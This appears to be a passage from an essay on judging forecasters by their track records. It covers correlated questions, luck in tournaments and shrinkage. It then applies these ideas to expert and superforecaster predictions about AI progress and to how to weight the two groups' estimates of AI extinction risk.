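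The figure of 216 applies only if both people answered the same questions. If they answered different ones, luck in each set adds noise. Someone who correctly gives a 70% chance to every event scores 0.09 or 0.49 on each, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The gap between two such people on separate questions has a standard deviation of about 0.26 per question, so detecting a true gap of 0.02 takes about 645 questions each.

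### Related questions count for less

The rule also assumes independent questions, and questions about AI rarely are. One strong new model can settle a dozen benchmark questions at once. If every pair of $N$ questions has the same correlation $\rho$, the effective number of questions is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Twenty AI benchmark questions correlated at 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent questions, since 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between questions.

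| Questions answered | Effective number if correlated at 0.05 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

A record can still become long enough if it covers many unrelated subjects. Suppose a forecaster answers 20 questions on each subject, and the questions are correlated at 0.5 within a subject and uncorrelated between subjects. The forecaster would then need about 113 subjects to match 216 independent questions.

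The relevant correlation is between the score gaps on different questions, and it depends on how the two people disagree. If one gives a higher probability on every benchmark, a year of fast AI progress improves that person's relative score on all the questions. Most of this effect cancels when each person is higher on about half the questions. The discount is therefore largest in disputes like the one over AI, where one side usually expects more progress on every question.

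Correlated questions also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American policy in 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners of the coming election. A gambler who assumes one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly has about an even chance of an excellent score. When many AI systems take part, the one at the top has probably won such a bet, so its score overstates its skill.

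Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the outcome dates have to differ between periods, so that the result of any one election is unknown in only one of them. For an existing record, an auditor can group the questions by whatever drove their outcomes, average the score gap within each group, and treat each group as one observation. If the lead disappears when one group is left out, it depends on a single event.

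### Why the winner may not be the best

Picking the best of many forecasters is harder than comparing two. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, the statistician David Aldous simulated contests with 100 questions whose true probabilities ran from 5% to 95%. Each contestant missed the true probability by a fixed amount, up or down at random. Contestants with a 10% error beat those with a 15% error about three times in four, and those with a 20% error 92% of the time.

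Aldous then entered 300 contestants in the same contest, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30%. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. The reason is easiest to see if every event has a true chance of 50%. The table gives total Brier scores over 100 such questions, where lower is better.

| Contestant's forecasts | Average total score | Standard deviation |
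|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 25 | 0 |
| 40% or 60%, at random | 26 | about 1 |
| 30% or 70%, at random | 29 | about 2 |

A perfect forecaster always scores exactly 25. A contestant whose forecasts are off by 10 percentage points beats that only about 15% of the time, but if 30 such contestants enter, the chance that at least one of them does is about 99%. In a field of 300, Aldous expects a winning score of about 23, which a perfect forecaster can't reach. Having many excellent forecasters in the field doesn't help one of them win either, because they all give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score.

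The result depends on some forecasters being almost exactly right. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with errors from 15% to 45%, the best forecasters became the most likely to win, although they won less often than one might expect. First place is therefore good evidence of skill in a weak field but poor evidence in a very strong one. As the best AI systems and the best humans converge on similar forecasts, first place on a leaderboard should become less informative.

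Aldous also warns that his contestants' errors are unrealistically independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them get a lucky pattern of answers. On the other hand, his contestants weren't trying to win. Paleka and colleagues mention a 2022 contest winner who said he chose his answers to maximise his chance of coming first, which meant giving up some accuracy on individual questions.

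Contest designs that remove this temptation have drawbacks. In *The randomness in prediction tournaments*, de Vries (2026) simulated two designs that choose the winner partly by lottery, and found that they would need an unrealistic number of questions to pick the best forecaster reliably. A third design, which scores people against a forecast built from the other entrants' answers, picked the best forecaster more often than the lotteries, but it would penalise a dissenter who turned out to be right.

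### Evidence that skill lasts

If luck decided everything, last year's scores would not predict this year's. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) tested this with more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 members of the Good Judgment Project made on 199 events over two years. It found that skill was "surprisingly consistent over time", although some sceptics had argued that success in predicting world politics comes from lucky matches between events and people's preconceptions.

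AI Impacts, citing Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, reports a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and accuracy in the next across all the project's forecasters. It also reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If status were pure luck, about 2% would have kept it.

The 70% figure and the 0.65 correlation are not easy to reconcile. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 implies that only about 27% of the top 2% would be in the top 2% again the following year. The elite teams that superforecasters joined may explain part of the difference, since teams in the project were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. The book's rule for keeping superforecaster status may also have been looser than finishing in the top 2% again. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*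 describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". The 70% figure is therefore evidence about people working in good teams, and the correlation is the better guide to individual skill.

Aldous's paradox is compatible with these results because picking a good group is much easier than picking the best person. On a bell curve, the top 2% score about 2.4 standard deviations above average. Many of them were lucky, but with a correlation of 0.65, the group should still score about 1.6 standard deviations above average the following year, even without help from teams.

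A good record is also more informative than ability tests, even when it is fairly short. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Participants took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge before forecasting, and the researchers measured how well these tests and each participant's growing record predicted accuracy on later questions.

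| | Season 1, volunteers | Season 2, paid online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 | 547 |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Average questions answered per person | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between skill in the first and second halves | 0.36–0.40 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Differences in accuracy explained by tests, age, gender and education | 14% | 11% |
| Differences in later accuracy explained once the record is included | 57% (after 80 questions) | 53% (after 200 questions) |

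In both seasons, once 20 questions had resolved, past performance, which includes activity as well as accuracy, predicted later accuracy better than the tests did. Among the volunteers, the best single predictor at first was how many forecasts a person had made, which partly reflects how often they updated. Past accuracy became the best predictor for them only after about 40 questions. Among the paid workers, who all did similar amounts of work, accuracy was the best predictor from the start.

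The threshold of 20 questions is a low standard because the aptitude tests were weak predictors. It also counts questions resolved in the tournament, and by the time 20 had resolved, the average paid worker had made only nine forecasts. A record that short predicts better than an aptitude test, but still poorly.

Himmelstein and colleagues also help to show how much a statistical model adds when people choose their own questions, which Bo and colleagues could not test because their records were nearly complete. With 80 questions resolved in the first season, predictions that used an item response model explained 57% of the differences in later accuracy, against 34% for predictions that used a simpler average. On a final set of held-out questions, the model's skill estimates correlated 0.41 with accuracy, against 0.28 for the simpler average. A faster model that adjusted only for timing and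 difficulty did about as well as the item response model on those questions.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend that organisers with enough time recruit thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. For organisers who can't wait, they review other clues to skill. Roughly from strongest to weakest, these are agreement with other forecasters, behaviour such as frequent updating, scores on ability tests, and expertise.

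### How platforms handle short records

Metaculus ran into the problem when it designed its accuracy leaderboard. It first ranked people by their average Peer score, and the leaders were people who had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the leaders became people who had answered between 30 and 40. When the threshold was raised or lowered, the leaders were still people who had answered just enough questions to meet it.

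An average over 30 questions has about 1.8 times the standard deviation of an average over 100, so the most extreme scores come from people who have answered just enough questions to qualify. Shorter contests have the same weakness, and Metaculus rejected medals for three- and six-month periods because luck affected the rankings too much.

Metaculus solved most of the problem by adding zeros to records shorter than 40 questions until they reached 40, which pulled them towards the average Peer score. Metaculus says that since 2024 it has instead divided the sum of a person's Peer scores by the sum of their coverage, counting any total coverage below 30 as 30. Someone who earns +50 on each of five questions, with full coverage, now gets 250 / 30, or 8.3, and ranks below someone who averages +15 on 60 questions.

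The rule is simple, but it stops adjusting scores once a person's coverage reaches 30. Someone who averages +20 on 30 questions ranks the same as someone who averages +20 on 300, although the second record is much stronger evidence. People with just over 30 questions probably still have a better chance of reaching the top than their skill warrants.

ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new AI system so that some of the system's questions can resolve.

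A platform can also publish the uncertainty with the result, as Wilson did for the summer 2026 tie between professionals and bots on Metaculus. The p-value for the professionals' lead of 0.26 points per question implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could plausibly range from a bot lead of 6 points to a professional lead of 6.5. The contest was long enough to rule out a lead as large as the professionals' 20 points in spring 2025, but not to show that the two teams are equally good. Confirming a true lead of 0.26 points would take nearly 600 times as many questions.

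### A worked shrinkage calculation

Requiring a gap to pass a significance test throws away most short records, which still contain some information. Shrinkage keeps them and pulls each score towards the average, more strongly the shorter the record. If $n$ is the effective number of questions, the formula is

$$\text{estimated lead}=\frac{n}{n+k}\times\text{observed lead}$$

Here the lead is how much better than average the person's Brier score is. The constant $k$ is the number of questions at which a record deserves half weight:

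$$k=\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the lead per question}}{\text{standard deviation of true skill between people}}\right)^2$$

If a person's lead varies by 0.15 per question and true skill varies between people by 0.03, then $k$ is 5², or 25.

Tournament results suggest that 25 is about right for $k$. When two records of $n$ questions each from the same people have a correlation of $r$, $k$ is about $n(1-r)/r$. According to AI Impacts, the Good Judgment Project forecasters whom Mellers and colleagues studied tried an average of 121 questions over two years, or about 60 a year. With a correlation of 0.65, $k$ is about 32. Himmelstein and colleagues' two seasons give values between about 11 and 23. These are rough estimates, because some people answered far more questions than others.

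Suppose three people have the records in the table. The newcomer's estimated lead is 10 / (10 + 25) × 0.060, or 0.017. The last column is the chance that each person is truly better than average, if skill and luck both follow bell curves.

| Record | Observed lead | Effective questions | Share of the lead kept | Estimated lead | Chance of being better than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, 10 unrelated questions | 0.060 | 10 | 29% | 0.017 | 75% |
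| Regular, 100 unrelated questions | 0.030 | 100 | 80% | 0.024 | 96% |
| AI specialist, 20 benchmark questions correlated at 0.5 | 0.060 | 1.9 | 7% | 0.004 | 56% |

The regular has the smallest observed lead but the largest estimated one. The AI specialist has the same average lead as the newcomer over twice as many questions, but is still estimated to be close to the average. A rule like Metaculus's, which divides the total lead by at least 30 and ignores correlation, would give leads of 0.020, 0.030 and 0.040 in the order of the table, and so rank the AI specialist first.

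The result also depends on which average the auditor pulls the score towards. The table uses the average of everyone in the contest. If the AI specialist belongs to a group whose members typically score 0.02 better than that, the estimate becomes 0.93 × 0.020 + 0.07 × 0.060, or about 0.023 instead of 0.004. With a record this short, the choice of group matters much more than the person's own forecasts, so an auditor should name the group and show how the estimate changes with a different one.

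## Testing whether a good record carries over to AI and long-run risk

A long record on elections and border disputes shows skill at forecasting those subjects. Researchers have to test whether that skill carries over to AI or to forecasts for 2100. In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed tournaments that would hold people accountable for short-run accuracy while they argued about long-run risks. The XPT, which began that summer, asked its 169 participants 172 questions, some due to resolve within three years and others not until 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

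### The XPT's short-run results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the scores on those 38 questions, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as domain experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and was not statistically significant. But with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 0.43 standard deviations or more, so the tournament could easily have missed a modest difference.

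On AI, the experts did better. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
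| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups were surprised all four times. The experts' 8.6% for Olympiad gold is close to the 8% that Christiano recorded earlier in 2022, and about half of Yudkowsky's 16%.

The more independent the four results are, the more strongly they favour the experts. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes the results are independent, and all four came out the same way because AI improved faster than people expected. If their correlation is 0.5, they are worth about 1.6 independent questions, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1. If they amount to one question, it is a little under 3 to 1.

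The superforecasters made up the ground elsewhere. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts expected more of it.

| Climate outcome in 2024 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

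The superforecasters expected less change in both fields, which hurt them on AI and helped them on climate. The equal overall scores may therefore reflect the mix of questions as much as the two groups. The experts would probably have scored higher with twice as many AI questions, and the superforecasters with twice as many on green hydrogen.

Individual participants of both kinds failed to beat either of two simple algorithms the institute scored, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change can't have worked on the AI tests, so that algorithm's good score must have come from the other questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only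 weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and none that it beat the trend algorithm.

A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which puts the typical member of that sample at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

### Accuracy and estimates of existential risk

The XPT's organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. They divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the quarters' median estimates of each risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The superforecasters' and domain experts' estimates of extinction from AI differ by a factor of about eight, and the short-run scores give no reason to prefer either.

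A study of this size could have missed a real relationship, both because of the number of participants and because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. The table shows how strong the true correlation between skill and risk estimates would have to be for an 80% chance of detecting it, with all 169 participants and with only the 111 who finished. The calculations use the earlier rule that a record of 25 independent questions deserves half weight.

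| Participants | Correlation needed between scores and risk estimates | True correlation needed if the 38 questions are independent | True correlation needed if they are worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 169 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 111 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would matter in practice, and the XPT could easily have missed it. If one standard deviation in participants' risk estimates is a factor of ten, someone one standard deviation more skilled than average would tend to give an estimate twice or half as high as the typical participant's, depending on the direction of the correlation.

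The true correlation may also be harder to see in this tournament than in a wider population, because the organisers had already chosen superforecasters for accuracy. People chosen this way differ less in skill, which weakens any correlation with skill.

Another problem is that the accuracy measure pools questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and bioweapons. People who worry about AI often expect it to advance quickly, so they may have scored better than the sceptics on the AI questions alone. Scoring those questions separately would be more relevant to AI risk, but the result would rest on a handful of closely correlated outcomes.

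### The AI Digest survey

A larger group of forecasters predicted how AI would progress during 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran the survey, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. The 421 respondents mostly came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The respondents were far from a random sample of the public or of AI researchers.

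The last column shows how often respondents' optional 80% intervals contained the true answer. Well-judged intervals would contain it about 80% of the time.

| Question for the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
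| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecasts were accurate on most of the benchmarks. While people were still answering, OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting figures, SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and FrontierMath to 24%. People who answered later therefore had an easier task, which is the timing problem described earlier.

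The revenue forecasts were the furthest off, partly because the starting figure was out of date. The $4.7 billion baseline used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct baseline. Revenue grew about 4.8 times. The respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, and they still underestimated revenue growth.

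They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. (It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question never resolved.) The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, and the largest error was on weapons, the area closest to catastrophe. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone on, but forecasting a danger is a different task from forecasting a benchmark score.

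Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group gave higher benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their mean accuracy scores on the five benchmarks were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively (p = 0.39), where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Judging from the p-value, the survey could reliably have detected a gap of about 0.24, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, so it rules out a large difference between the groups.

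That result is limited evidence because the five benchmarks all depended on how fast AI improved in one year, and slightly faster progress in 2025 would have favoured the people with short timelines. The benchmarks also test only part of what the two groups disagree about. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree largely about how much benchmarks reveal about real progress. Two people who disagree in this way could predict the same benchmark scores for 2026 and still differ by twenty years on when AGI will arrive.

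### Metaculus on AI questions

Metaculus examined its own AI record in 2023, after critics described it as close to chance. It analyzed 64 yes/no questions and 88 questions with a numerical or date answer. It scored the second group by averaging Brier scores over every possible threshold, so the scores for the two groups are roughly comparable.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | Error, 88 numerical questions |
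|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No-information baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The critics' figure of 0.237 came from a smaller subset of the questions. Metaculus is right that 0.207 beats chance, since random guesses between 0% and 100% would average 0.33. But the 0.25 baseline, the score for always saying 50%, is easy to beat. In an overlapping set of AI questions, about 37% resolved Yes, and saying 37% every time would have scored 0.232.

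The community scored 0.207 on AI questions, worse than its average of about 0.126 across all subjects in early 2023. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would on average score worse than 0.207 on any question with a true chance between 30% and 70%. The 64 AI questions are too few to show whether the community's score reflects difficulty or poor judgement. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, it still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

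The most useful comparison for testing transfer is between the first two rows. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to forecasters who have done well on questions of all kinds, then pushes the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. It beat the plain median by 0.025 on yes/no questions about AI, as one would expect if general records carry over, but did slightly worse on numerical questions. The push towards the extremes could account for either result, and it would take roughly 60 to 140 independent questions to distinguish even the larger gap from luck, depending on how far apart the two forecasts usually were. So the site's record is mild evidence that weighting people by past accuracy helps on short-run AI questions.

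### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public regularly since the summer of 2025. Murphy and colleagues say it aims to map what these groups believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, so most of its questions have not resolved yet. Results on the questions that have resolved, or nearly have, go in the same direction as the XPT's.

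The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey in which the median expert expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026, and 33% by 2030. AI passed 33% soon after the survey closed. It had reached 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd, a panel member whose own forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was well above every group's average. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July.

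The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares its answers with those from the first survey. Panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity.

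| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected effect by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year AI does 8-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts in nine months, and the gap between the two groups halved. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI exists before 2100. If it happens, the superforecasters' median year is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. The change could mean that superforecasters respond well to evidence, one of the habits that earned them the title. It also makes their 2022 views on AI out of date, so anyone quoting the XPT as the superforecasters'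 opinion should give the date.

Even the new forecasts soon looked as though they might be too low. When the survey opened, the best AI system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours at 80% success. On 8 May, METR added an Anthropic model that could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the median forecast for the end of the year.

Groups that agree about the pace of AI progress still disagree about its consequences. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Participants in the 22-person collaboration made nearly identical forecasts of AI's abilities by 2100 but very different forecasts of disaster.

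*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that a question about "rapid" AI progress asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description, not how likely rapid progress was. Someone certain that progress will be moderate, but who expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25%. The published report described the result as though it were the probability experts gave to rapid progress.

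### Is forecasting AI a separate skill?

People who favour superforecasters' views on AI have some good evidence. In the Good Judgment Project, the same people stayed accurate for years as the news changed, which would be odd if their skill were limited to one subject. In the XPT, superforecasters were as accurate as specialists on questions in the specialists' own fields. *EconoTimes' Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, in which forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened in all 12 subject areas. That study concerns crowds rather than individuals, and it also found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas, so it provides only limited support.

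Good Judgment adds that superforecasters do best in novel situations with little data, which roughly describes AI risk. It based this on superforecasters' lead on ForecastBench's market questions, but they had lost that lead by July 2026, so the argument now needs better evidence than a leaderboard ranking.

The argument that forecasting AI is a separate skill starts with forecasters' repeated underestimates of progress. Superforecasters' predictions were too slow on all four XPT outcomes, by more than the experts' each time, and the LEAP forecasts were too slow again. Expecting little change works on most geopolitical questions but fails on a technology that improves every few months. Someone who knows how much money companies are about to spend and how much computing power they are about to use has a reason to expect more change. But expertise in AI research isn't the same as expertise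 in forecasting AI. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Forecasting AI may also be too broad to be one skill. Metaculus's AI questions cover export bans, company strategy and legislation, where a political forecaster should do well, but also benchmark scores and hardware, where an engineer should. Extinction by 2100 depends on both kinds of development and on much else.

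The natural test is whether people who did well on the XPT's other questions also did well on its AI questions, but there are too few AI outcomes for it to show much. Suppose the same underlying skill produced both sets of scores, so that the true correlation was 1. If four of the 38 questions were about AI and all 38 were independent, the two scores would still have a correlation of only about 0.28, because four questions measure skill poorly. If the four AI outcomes carry only as much information as 1.6 independent questions, the correlation is 0.19. With 111 people, the test would probably miss a correlation that small, so it could not distinguish complete transfer from none.

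The evidence from both sides fits a middle position. The comparison with the public suggests that general forecasting skill helps with short-run AI questions. Knowing the field adds something when AI departs from the status quo. No study yet shows that either advantage holds for forecasts as far out as 2100.

AI forecasters might make transfer easier to study, because a system can answer thousands of questions that would exhaust a panel of people. Alexander mentions one untested kind, conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers could measure how a system's accuracy declines as questions become longer-range or less familiar. People might not show the same pattern, but researchers could then check whether they do.

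### What the 2030 questions can test

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made the case for AI risk widely known, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom says yes, the result favours the experts by 9 to 1, and a judge with no initial preference would move to 90% for the experts. If he doesn't, it favours the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1, and the same judge would move to 52% for the superforecasters. The question could therefore provide strong evidence against the superforecasters but only weak evidence for them, and it depends on one man's opinion of what counts as AGI.

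Other questions cover labour force participation in rich countries, US spending on computer research, and the share of US GDP from software and information services. They are closer to the real disagreement than another benchmark would be, because people who agree that AI will pass tests often disagree about whether it will change the economy. Some questions won't separate superforecasters from experts. For example, both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030.

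The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to use the 2030 batch to compare people's short-run accuracy with their accuracy at five to eight years. The test could detect a strong relationship but not a weak one. If each batch is equivalent to 15 independent questions, a true correlation of 0.8 between short-run and medium-run skill would appear as about 0.30, which 111 people would probably be enough to detect. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero with that sample.

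Participants in the 22-person collaboration looked for better questions, ones that would resolve by 2030 and would, on average, change their estimates of AI risk the most. A forecaster's current estimate should equal the probability-weighted average of their possible later estimates, which limits how much any single question can be expected to change it. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12%, would raise it to 1% after some alarming result, and gives that result a 5% chance. If the result doesn't happen, the estimate should fall only to about 0.07%, so most of the time the sceptic will learn almost nothing. The 2030 questions on catastrophe itself have the same weakness, because most participants gave those events very low probabilities.

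## Turning a record into a weight

The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and its experts put it at 3%. Anyone who has to act on these estimates must decide how much weight to give each. Someone who ignores the groups' track records and weights the estimates equally has also made that decision.

### The odds rule

Bayes' theorem, the basic rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can turn a record into a weight. Suppose a judge thinks that one of two forecasters, A and B, has the right picture of the world but doesn't know which. After each outcome, the judge multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

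$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{outcome})}{P(B\mid\text{outcome})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

A judge who favoured Christiano over Yudkowsky by 3 to 1 before an AI won Olympiad gold should favour him by only 1.5 to 1 afterwards, because Yudkowsky had given that result twice the probability Christiano had. The gap between their log scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so each point of lead in total log score multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

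For several outcomes, the rule needs the probability that each group gave to all of them happening. The XPT asked about each of its four AI outcomes separately. If each group thought the four were unrelated, its joint probability is the product of its answers, 0.20% for the experts and 0.0031% for the superforecasters, which gives the ratio of about 65 to 1. If each group instead thought the four were as strongly correlated as its answers allow, its joint probability is its lowest single answer, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the ratio is 3.7 to 1. Treating the four results as one typical question gives 2.8 to 1, the geometric mean of the four ratios.

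A judge who began with no preference would therefore put the chance that the experts have the better picture at 98.5% on the first reading and 74% on the last. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups did about equally well, so the same judge would stay near 50%.

### Choosing only the AI questions

Narrowing the 38 questions to four is a selection effect, and it puts the experts ahead. Multiplying the four ratios as if they were independent is a separate mistake.

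Picking out the AI questions is still defensible if they are picked for their subject. In 2022, someone who wanted to know whom to trust about AI could have set the other questions aside before any of them resolved. A fair check is whether that person would have made the same choice if the superforecasters had won the AI questions and lost the rest. A sceptic can reply that extinction has more in common with the tournament's questions about nuclear and biological weapons than with a mathematics test. Since both choices are defensible, there is reason to give the other questions some weight.

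A judge can instead count the less relevant questions at part strength, by raising their combined ratio to a power below 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the superforecasters' lead on the other 34 questions exactly cancels the experts' lead of 65 to 1. The institute compared the groups with a different accuracy measure, so the true figure could be quite different. Counting the 34 at half strength, a power of ½, leaves the experts ahead by √65, or about 8 to 1.

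The discount for related questions has to apply to both sides. If a judge cuts the AI evidence to 2.8 to 1 because the results were related, but leaves the other 34 questions at full strength, the superforecasters come out ahead by 23 to 1. The climate questions were probably also related, since the forecasters were too optimistic about both green hydrogen and carbon capture.

### Combining two numbers

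If the weights are the chances that each group is right, the combined estimate is an ordinary weighted average. Another method averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives a weighted geometric mean of the odds. This suits a judge who thinks both groups are estimating the same quantity and each is off by some factor.

| Weight on experts to weight on superforecasters | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
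|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1.04% | 0.64% |
| 1 to 1 | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 3 to 1 | 2.35% | 1.80% |
| 65 to 1 | 2.96% | 2.91% |

With equal weights, switching from the ordinary average to the geometric mean lowers the estimate by about as much as keeping the ordinary average and giving the superforecasters three times the experts' weight. The ordinary average stays closer to the experts' higher number. A combined estimate of 1% requires a 24% weight on the experts with the ordinary average and 47% with the geometric mean.

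The averaging method matters more when the forecasts are further apart. In the 22-person collaboration, the two groups' medians were 20% and 0.12%. With equal weights, the ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. Two people who use the same weights could therefore report risks that differ by a factor of six.

Pooling all the participants' forecasts also assigns a weight to each group, usually without anyone noticing. Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction from AI by 2100. Counting each person equally therefore gives the superforecasters about three times the experts' weight, only because more of them took part.

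The choice can reverse a practical decision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the XPT to assess whether speeding up science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. It derived an annual extinction risk of 0.02286% from the experts' forecasts and 0.00016% from the superforecasters'. On the experts' figure, faster science does net harm if the long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of today's global welfare. On the superforecasters' figure, the threshold is roughly 20,000 to 100,000 years. An equal-weight average of the two risks is 0.0115%, about half the experts' figure, and making the superforecasters' estimate a thousand times lower would barely change that average. The geometric mean is 0.0019%, about six times lower than the average.

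### What weighting by accuracy gains

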